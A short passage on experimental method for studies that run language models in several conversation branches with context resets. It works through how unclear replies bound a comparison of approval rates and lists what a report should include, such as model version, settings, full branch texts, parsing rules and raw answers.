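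Unclear replies distort a comparison of branches most when they are more common in one branch than in another. Suppose branch C has 68 approvals, 22 rejections and 10 unclear replies in 100 runs. The approval rate among clear replies is 0.76, but the true rate could be from 0.68 to 0.78. If branch D has an approval rate of 0.50 and no unclear replies, the effect of the visible approval is between 0.18 and 0.28, before allowing for sampling error.

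A report on a study with context resets should therefore include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs and any change of version along the way
- the temperature, reasoning budget, output limit and any tools or memory features
- the full text of every branch, including the system prompt and all edits to the conversation
- the number of patches, conversations and runs per branch, with the sources that patches share
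- the equivalence margin, if there is one, and when the researcher set it
- the rule for reading verdicts, and the number of unparsed answers in each branch
- the raw answer from every run, so that others can repeat the analysis
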